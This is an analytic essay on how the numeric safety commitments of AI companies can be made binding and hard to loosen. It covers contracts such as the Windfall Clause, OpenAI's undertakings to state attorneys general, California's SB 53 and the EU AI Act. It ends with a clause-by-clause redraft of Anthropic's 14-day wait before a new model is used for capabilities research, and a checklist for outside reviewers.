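A contract lets the other party go to court, which a trustee with only a right to be consulted cannot do. Contracts work best when the other party would lose money if the company loosened the number, as Microsoft would if OpenAI lowered the ceiling on its payments to Microsoft. A promise to the public has no other party with the right to sue and a financial reason to do so unless the drafter creates one.

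O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *The Windfall Clause*, which proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise, while large profits are still unlikely, to share any extreme profits for the common good. A company would owe little or nothing at ordinary levels of profit, and a rising share as its profits grew relative to world economic output.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion. Under a clause, a company must pay 1 percent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of that output, and 20 percent of its profits between 1 and 10 percent of it. A company that earns $5 trillion would owe $809 billion. If world output had doubled to $200 trillion, it would owe $618 billion on the same profit. World output is a sensible base because no company can easily manipulate it, and because the clause keeps applying only to profits that are extreme for their time.

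Enforcing the clause is harder than calculating the payment. Courts often refuse to enforce a promise if the promisor got nothing in return, so the company needs to receive something, perhaps the same promise from its rivals. Shareholders might also argue that the directors had given away the shareholders' money. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that Delaware courts would probably allow the clause, because those courts usually defer to directors who can link a donation to the company's long-term interests. But nobody has tested this on a payment of $800 billion.

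The company could also avoid the debt without breaking its word, by moving profits to an affiliate that never signed or spending them on more computing power before they appear in its accounts. It would be most tempted to do this when the debt was largest, and by then it might be richer than anyone trying to collect. A contract can cover affiliates and successors and let an outside auditor determine profit, but it can't ensure that courts could still restrain a company that earns a twentieth of world output.

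The parties to a contract can also change it by agreement. A single charity that depended on the company might release the company from a much larger future payment in return for a modest one now. Naming several beneficiaries, each with its own right to sue and to refuse an amendment, makes this harder.

The invented pledge is better suited to a contract than the Windfall Clause is, because the sums are small and due every year. Under the pledge, the company already promises to pay any shortfall to outside researchers. If it made that promise in a contract with three named research institutes, each would have a reason to check the accounts and a right to sue.

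### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

An attorney general can act for people who have no agreement with a company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used this role to obtain undertakings about who would control the company, but they did not object to ending the profit cap.

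OpenAI signed its undertakings to California in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Several of them affect numeric commitments:

- The nonprofit's safety committee may halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in its own rights over the company.
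- The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change and charge the nonprofit for the reasonable cost.
- The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

The committee's power to override a threshold is a useful protection if OpenAI raises the threshold too far, because the committee can still refuse what the new number would permit. It cannot use the override to be more lenient than the number.

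But the undertakings protect the people who control the numbers much better than they protect the numbers. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to notify California when it changes a capability threshold or reinterprets its compute pledge. For the changes the memorandum does cover, the state must be notified but can't block them on its own. If the attorney general objected, the 21 days would give the state time to ask a court to intervene, but it would have to persuade the judge.

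The nonprofit's independence is also limited. OpenAI lists eleven directors of the nonprofit, and ten of them also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. OpenAI argues that the overlap avoids fragmented governance. Directors who sit on both boards also know more about the company than outsiders would.

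An attorney general can also come under pressure. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs and the more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to California, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters there. An elected official has reason to avoid driving the company away. A future attorney general could also release OpenAI from the memorandum, because the two sides can agree to end it.

### What SB 53 requires when a framework changes

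The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes a voluntary promise partly binding. A large developer must publish, "implement", and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't set them.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. It must publish and justify any material modification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to get approval, give advance notice, or show that the new version is as strict as the old one. The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company initially decides whether it must publish a change.

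Suppose a company's framework requires dangerous-capability tests at least every 90 days. If the company runs its next test on day 100, it has broken the law. But if it changes the interval to 180 days on day 89, it appears to be in compliance, and it has until day 119 to publish the change. The attorney general might reasonably argue that a revision doesn't count until the company publishes it, but the law doesn't settle the point.

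The law does discourage dishonest justifications. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, although it has a defense if it acted reasonably and in good faith. A company that loosened a threshold to save money and blamed new scientific evidence would take a legal risk. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general, which matters because outsiders would rarely discover the real reason for a change.

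Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute reached a rate of about $1 million every 13 minutes. A developer that weighed only the fine against a delayed model would pay the fine, though a lawsuit could also hurt its reputation, and several violations could lead to several penalties.

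Drafters also need to check which document the law covers. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy may meet some regulatory requirements, but that it uses separate compliance documents where a law such as SB 53 requires something different. A number that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore have no legal force, so it is safest in the framework that the company publishes under the statute.

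Legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition before it became law, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold for its strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Some of this may have been reasonable, since the paperwork would burden small developers much more than large ones. But critics had to win these changes only once, and restoring the audits would now take a new law.

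### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whatever the provider's own framework says. If the provider loosens a threshold in its framework, the European Commission can still find that the provider's safeguards no longer meet the legal duty.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

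The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. This protects the company from an arbitrary decision, though the possibility of a larger fine makes an appeal slightly risky. The weakness of the European approach is that a broad duty to reduce risk contains no number, so the Commission has to prove that a particular safeguard is inadequate, and the company knows more about that safeguard than anyone else.

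### Levy and Spiller on lasting promises

Governments that regulate utilities face the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Once a telephone company has spent billions on cables it can't move, the government can please voters by forcing prices below the cost of the investment. Investors who expect this won't pay for the cables, so a government that wants the cables built has to make a promise about prices that its successors will find hard to break.

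*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines. It concludes that very different regulatory systems can work if they have limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changes to the system itself, and an institution able to enforce both. Without these restraints, investors have little reason to believe regulatory promises.

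The best legal form for a commitment depends on the country. Chile wrote detailed pricing rules into a statute, which gives good protection where legislation is hard to change. In Britain, a government with a majority in Parliament can change a statute fairly easily. Levy and Spiller thought an operating licence gave better protection there, because it worked like a contract and the regulator could not simply rewrite it.

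Their restraints protect companies from governments, whereas a safety commitment has to protect the public from a company. The reasoning still applies, because in both cases someone can gain by changing a promise after others have relied on it. SB 53 provides an enforcer but hardly limits changes to the framework. OpenAI's memorandum with California limits some changes to the company's structure and names a court, but it leaves the company almost full discretion over thresholds. Neither applies all three restraints to the numbers themselves.

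British regulators wrote each price cap into the company's licence. At first, a regulator could change a cap only with the company's consent or a supportive report from the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. Since 2011 the energy regulator, Ofgem, has been able to change a licence without the company's consent. It must publish the proposal with reasons and allow at least 28 days for comments, and the change normally takes effect no sooner than 56 days after the decision. The company can appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority, and so can Citizens Advice on behalf of consumers.

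Two features of this system would be valuable for AI: the company can't change the number alone, and the public's representative can challenge a number for being too loose. In practice, British appeals may still favor companies, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

An AI regulator would also struggle to find independent experts. A report by Ziosi and others on how to implement SB 53 notes that one of its contributors, the former trustee Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, another is at OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives reports of AI safety incidents. Moves like these spread knowledge, but they also mean that a regulator's staff may have just left the companies they regulate or may soon join them.

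### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these holders can enforce a number without knowing what the company is doing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals followed.

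This would make several kinds of loosening easier to detect. For example, an evaluator who sees internal budgets could tell whether a company has started counting ordinary product work as safety research, which probably would not be clear from the annual report alone.

But access doesn't give an evaluator the power to block a change. A bank supervisor has legal authority to order a bank to fix a problem, while an evaluator invited by a company can only complain, publish what the agreement allows, or leave. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the deficiencies testers find.

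Evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may also come to share their views, and an organization that depends on access will hesitate to do anything that might lose it. Anthropic's rules for the external reviewers of its risk reports address part of this problem. Reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organizations should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The same rules would suit embedded evaluators. A drafter could also require that evaluators rotate regularly and have the right to report directly to whoever can enforce the commitment.

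Legislation could supply the missing authority. Rubio-Licht reported in September that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to accept embedded evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader federal law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI advances, partly to keep models from taking over the work of improving their successors.

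*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one option in which each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety work. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent, which would discourage them from secretly using it to improve their models. Auditors would therefore not need to decide what counts as safety. The government would measure what the best models can do and adjust the two minimums accordingly.

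Under that arrangement, the government can change the number and auditors check compliance. A company has only 5 percent of its compute left for everything else, so each adjustment would matter a great deal. If the government lowered the safety minimum from 25 to 20 percent and kept the other minimum at 70, the unrestricted share would double. Such a law would need notice, published reasons and a right of appeal as much as any company policy does.

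### Whether to write the number into law

The strongest argument for legislation is that only a law can bind a company that never made the commitment. Without one, a company that keeps a burdensome commitment may fall behind rivals that made none. In February 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow development alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor. Rivals can't easily solve the problem with a private agreement, either. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

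The case against early legislation is that lawmakers will choose a poor number and then find it hard to correct. The 10^26 compute threshold in SB 53 already misses some of the most capable models. An early law also gives companies a single target to lobby while legislators depend heavily on them for technical advice. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma because it requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use.

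A federal law could loosen existing commitments, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a weak national threshold could replace a stricter state requirement. Companies that support federal legislation may sincerely want strong rules, but they would also benefit if a single lenient number replaced several demanding ones.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the statute doesn't contain the number. Legislators can be fairly confident now that a company should publish its thresholds, follow them, admit auditors and give notice before loosening them, but they are much less sure what the thresholds should be. The statute could therefore impose those duties and let a regulator set the numbers, with a deadline for each review and a right of appeal for both companies and the public's representatives.

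Companies would still lobby, but they would lobby the regulator, which has to give reasons that a court can examine. Judges rejected the American telephone regulator's explanation for X, for example. A legislature can raise a threshold from $100 million to $500 million without explaining why. Delegation also has a serious drawback when the technology moves quickly, because a consultation and an appeal could take longer than developing the next model. The regulator would therefore need the power to tighten a number immediately and hear the appeal afterwards, while any loosening would wait until the appeal was finished.

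Congress has not passed such a law, so a drafter in late 2026 has to combine weaker holders. For the invented pledge, the company could put the floor in the framework it publishes under SB 53, which would let the attorney general act if the company ignored it. The company could also require an independent trust's approval before the board lowers the floor, and sign an agreement with the three research institutes to pay any shortfall, so that they could sue for the money. To escape the pledge quietly, the company would have to deal with all three, although none of them could stop a rival from spending nothing.

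## Drafting and testing one commitment: a waiting period before new models do AI research

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes the full one-sentence commitment and criticizes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment is short enough for a drafter to examine every parameter, rewrite it, and compare how well the two versions would hold up.

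### What Anthropic promised

Amodei adopted the waiting period "as an experiment" and called it a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He said the waiting period might grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) points out that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

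Amodei doesn't think AI can build its own successor without people yet, but he thinks it may soon. He thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. In the same essay, he proposed a longer waiting period for federal law.

| | Anthropic's pledge | Amodei's proposal for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
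| Forbidden use | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities | Any use that enhances the capabilities of future frontier models |
| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A qualified agency, which could increase it substantially |

The proposed law requires a longer wait for each model than the pledge does, but it might apply to fewer models. A company that trained six frontier models in a year would wait 84 days in total under the pledge. If only one of the six were significantly more capable, the law would require 60 to 90 days, which is about the same. The law would also forbid more work during the wait, because it restricts work based on its effect on future models rather than its purpose, which is the pledge's test.

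BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and rivals. At the same time, Anthropic did accept a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

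### Whether 14 days is enough

Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop unilaterally, wrote that the offer nearly left him speechless. He assumed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, and he thought six generations might be a large overestimate. He also objected that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same.

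Häggström's total assumes that no progress happens during the wait, as he acknowledges. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take just over nine days with the new one, so each wait delays them by less than five days. Six waits delay them by 28 days, a third of his total.

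A more detailed model gives similarly modest results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that if Anthropic kept up 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and for the longer waits he generously assumed that they started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. By the same method, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

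Lifland still considers the 14 days worthwhile, partly as practice for longer waits. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he expects a slowdown that long to require an international agreement.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the strategy behind such pledges. Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread through competition. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect, but he calls the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate" and says that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race.

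In the essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is an argument against stopping altogether, and it would support a 30-day wait as much as a 14-day one.

### Five parameters in one sentence

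Anthropic could weaken the pledge through any of these parameters. The figures are invented, except for the two capability scores.

| Parameter | How it could loosen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The number of days | The wait overlaps with testing that Anthropic would do anyway | If testing takes 10 days, the pledge adds only 4 |
| When training ends | Staff use unfinished versions of the model | A model that is useful 40 days before training ends does 40 days of research before the wait begins |
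| Which models advance the frontier | Anthropic compares new models with its best unreleased one | A model that scores 183 beats the best public model (179.4) but not Anthropic's best internal one (186.3) |
| What counts as capabilities research | Anthropic calls some of the work engineering | If 60 of every 100 hours are research and 30 are engineering that speeds it up, the pledge stops 60 hours instead of 90 |
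| How long the experiment lasts | Anthropic ends it after one model | 14 days of waiting in total, instead of 84 in a year with six models |

*Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) reported the two scores, which come from Anthropic's capability index. The gap between them matters because "the frontier" could mean the best model anyone can use or the best model that exists. A company that improves its models in private can satisfy the looser reading for months.

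It is also hard to say when training ends, because a developer can save a version of a model, called a checkpoint, and keep training from there. LessWrong user dprkay, commenting on a METR graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), interprets some unreleased Anthropic models as checkpoints of models that were also released. The unreleased and released versions were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart on the index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. If Anthropic treated the better checkpoint as the same model, it could use those three weeks of progress without waiting.

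An outsider can measure the wait's effective value as the number of days each year when Anthropic is barred from using its newest model for capabilities research.

| Schedule | Models that wait | Days of waiting a year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model every 120 days | 3 of 3 | 42 | 12% |
| A new model every 60 days | 6 of 6 | 84 | 23% |
| Every 60 days, but Anthropic decides that four don't advance the frontier | 2 of 6 | 28 | 8% |
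| A new model every 30 days | 12 of 12 | 168 | 46% |

An interval of 120 days is realistic for entirely new models, because outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). But further training of an existing model can produce a better version much sooner.

Classifying four of the six models as ordinary removes two thirds of the total waiting time. To remove as much by shortening the waiting period, Anthropic would have to cut it from 14 days to fewer than 5, which people would notice.

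With twelve new models a year, researchers spend nearly half the year without the newest one, so the pledge is stricter by this measure. But the measure exaggerates the change, because on any schedule researchers get each model 14 days later than they otherwise would. Still, a company that has to wait twelve times a year will find the pledge much more burdensome than one that waits three times, so it will have more reason to decide that the pledge doesn't cover some of its models.

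### The redraft

The following redraft is an illustration that Anthropic has neither proposed nor adopted. It keeps the 14-day wait so that any difference between the versions comes from the wording.

> 1. This waiting period is meant to give people time to test each new model before it helps build the next one.
> 2. For 14 days, the company will not use a covered model for capabilities work.
> 3. This pledge covers any model, released or not, that scores at least 1 point higher on the company's capability index than the best model that has completed a waiting period. It also covers any model that the embedded evaluators judge better at AI research.
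> 4. The 14 days begin when the company gives the evaluators the finished model. The company also will not use an unfinished version for capabilities work if that version meets the test in clause 3. A model that is trained further counts as a new model.
> 5. Capabilities work means any work that could improve other AI models or speed up their development, including writing code and producing training data. Doubtful cases count as capabilities work. Safety testing and security repairs do not, but the company will not use their results to improve other models' capabilities until the 14 days end.
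> 6. The company may repair a serious security flaw in its training systems immediately if it logs the repair and tells the evaluators within 24 hours.
> 7. The company will publish the results of this experiment by October 1, 2027. The waiting period will continue after December 31, 2027, unless the board votes to end it. Any change that loosens this pledge, including ending it, needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval and 90 days' public notice with reasons.
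> 8. Any use of a covered model for capabilities work during the 14 days is a breach, even if accidental. The company will publish the breach within a week and restart the 14 days. After each waiting period, it will publish the dates, the model's score and the number of repairs under clause 6.

The comparison in clause 3 prevents a company from avoiding the wait by releasing many small updates. If each model were compared only with the one just before it, a company could train a slightly better version every week and never wait, because a week of progress at 29 points a year is about 0.6 points, which is within the one-point margin. Under clause 3, an update within the margin doesn't wait, so it never becomes the model that later ones are compared with. Small gains therefore add up until a version exceeds the margin, which takes about 13 days at 29 points a year and about 18 days at 20.

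Clause 3 still relies on an index that Anthropic calculates itself and that models may outgrow. The evaluators' judgment is meant to cover that case. A one-point difference may also be a measurement error, so the company will sometimes wait 14 days for a model that is no better than the last one, which is tolerable because the wait is so short.

Clause 4 is probably the most burdensome for the company. It stops the company from using a strong unfinished model during the last weeks of training, which might slow the company more than the 14-day wait does. Without the clause, though, the company could simply record a later end date for training.

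The redraft is about ten times as long as the original, and few people will remember more of it than "14 days". Most of the added text answers questions that Anthropic's staff will have to settle anyway when they apply the pledge. If they settle them in an internal document, outsiders won't know the answers.

### Both versions in five situations

Releases may keep getting faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Suppose Anthropic goes from releasing a new model every 120 days to one every 30. Under the original pledge, it can describe the monthly models as updates that don't advance the frontier, and the total wait per year falls from 42 days to zero. Each monthly model would gain about 2.4 points, so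 the redraft covers all twelve and the total rises to 168 days. Anthropic could argue that the redraft has become stricter than anyone intended. It might be right, but it would have to say so publicly, and the models it finished during the 90 days' notice would still have to wait.

A rival might not wait at all. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the day Amodei published his essay. Constantin reports that, the day before, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. If Anthropic had a 60-day lead over a rival that didn't wait, Lifland's medians suggest that 14-day waits would use up about a quarter of that lead by the time AI fully automated AI research, while waits of 60 to 90 days would use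 up all of it. This is the strongest argument for the shorter wait, but it won't persuade Häggström, who thinks a company endangering the world should delay regardless of what its rivals do.

Under the original pledge, Anthropic could respond to the rival by ending the experiment that afternoon. The redraft contains no exception for rivals. If the company trained a model every 60 days and the Trust agreed to end the pledge, the company would have to observe one or two more waits during the notice period, for a total of at most 28 days. A longer wait would need a narrow exception that required independent proof, but a 14-day wait causes too little delay to justify one.

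Disputes over definitions are almost certain. In November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing means or how to do it. Suppose that on the fifth day of a wait, the new model rewrites some low-level code so that the company's chips run 10 percent faster. Amodei described making chip calculations more efficient as one of the "mundane and unremarkable" ways AI companies have used AI for years. But if a 100-day training run is about to start, the faster code would finish it nine days sooner, recovering most of the 14-day wait.

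Anthropic could fairly call this engineering under the original wording, since the immediate aim was to save computing time. The redraft counts it as capabilities work, along with a lot of harmless work, such as fixing a shared software library that researchers use. The company would have to give those jobs to an older model for two weeks, which is a nuisance but not a serious loss.

The original pledge handles a security emergency well. If the new model is the best at finding flaws, Anthropic can use it immediately, because security work isn't capabilities research. This exception is valuable because Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the finding. But the exception could also hide capabilities research. Suppose the model makes 40 repairs to the training systems during a wait, and 3 of them also make training faster.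 Under the original pledge, nobody outside the security team would know. Under the redraft, the evaluators would see all 40 within a day and could ask the company to delay the speed improvements in those 3 until the wait ended. The redraft is worse if reporting slows down urgent repairs, so the company should report them afterwards and never need permission first.

New management would be the hardest test of the commitment, because a successor may not share Amodei's reasons for it. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19. Investors have not reacted badly to the pledge so far. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, Parekh notes, and rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the essay, although other news may have contributed. If the price fell later, a new chief executive could announce that the experiment had succeeded and was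 over without breaching the original wording.

Under the redraft, the new chief executive would need the agreement of the board and the Trust, and 90 days, to change the pledge. The pledge would continue if everyone forgot about it. But a determined management could choose a more favorable index or wait for new trustees. The redraft would make these moves slower and easier to see, though someone would still have to check for them.

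### A checklist for an outside reviewer

The reviewer could be an embedded evaluator, an auditor or a journalist with access to the published records. The steps use the waiting period as an example, but they also apply to other numeric commitments.

1. Write down what would count as a breach before looking at the evidence. For the original pledge, the only clear case is a model that Anthropic itself says advances the frontier, doing work that Anthropic itself calls capabilities research, within 14 days of the date Anthropic gives for the end of training. If a reviewer can't describe any realistic breach, the company should clarify the commitment first.

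2. Recompute the effective value from the records. List every model trained that year, released or not, with the date training ended and the date it first did capabilities work. Six models should produce 84 days of waiting. If the records show 28, ask for the reason behind each missing period. With access to the computing logs, check a random sample of the jobs each model ran during its wait. If 2 percent of the jobs broke the rule, a sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

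3. Compare the current version with the previous one and the first one, line by line. Include the documents that define its terms, such as the rules for calculating the capability index. A change from "each model that advances the frontier" to "each model that significantly advances the frontier" adds one word and could exempt most models.

4. Log every waiver and exception, with its date, length, reason and the person who approved it. Then add them up. Four exceptions of 5 days each remove 20 of the 84 days, even if each one seemed reasonable. If the same reason appears three times, the rule probably needs a permanent correction.

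5. For each change, check who gained and whether the purpose survived. Suppose the company cuts the wait from 14 days to 10 because its testers now work faster. In a year with six models it gains 24 days. That is a correction if the testers really did finish their usual tests within 10 days on the last few models, and the reviewer should ask to see the dates.
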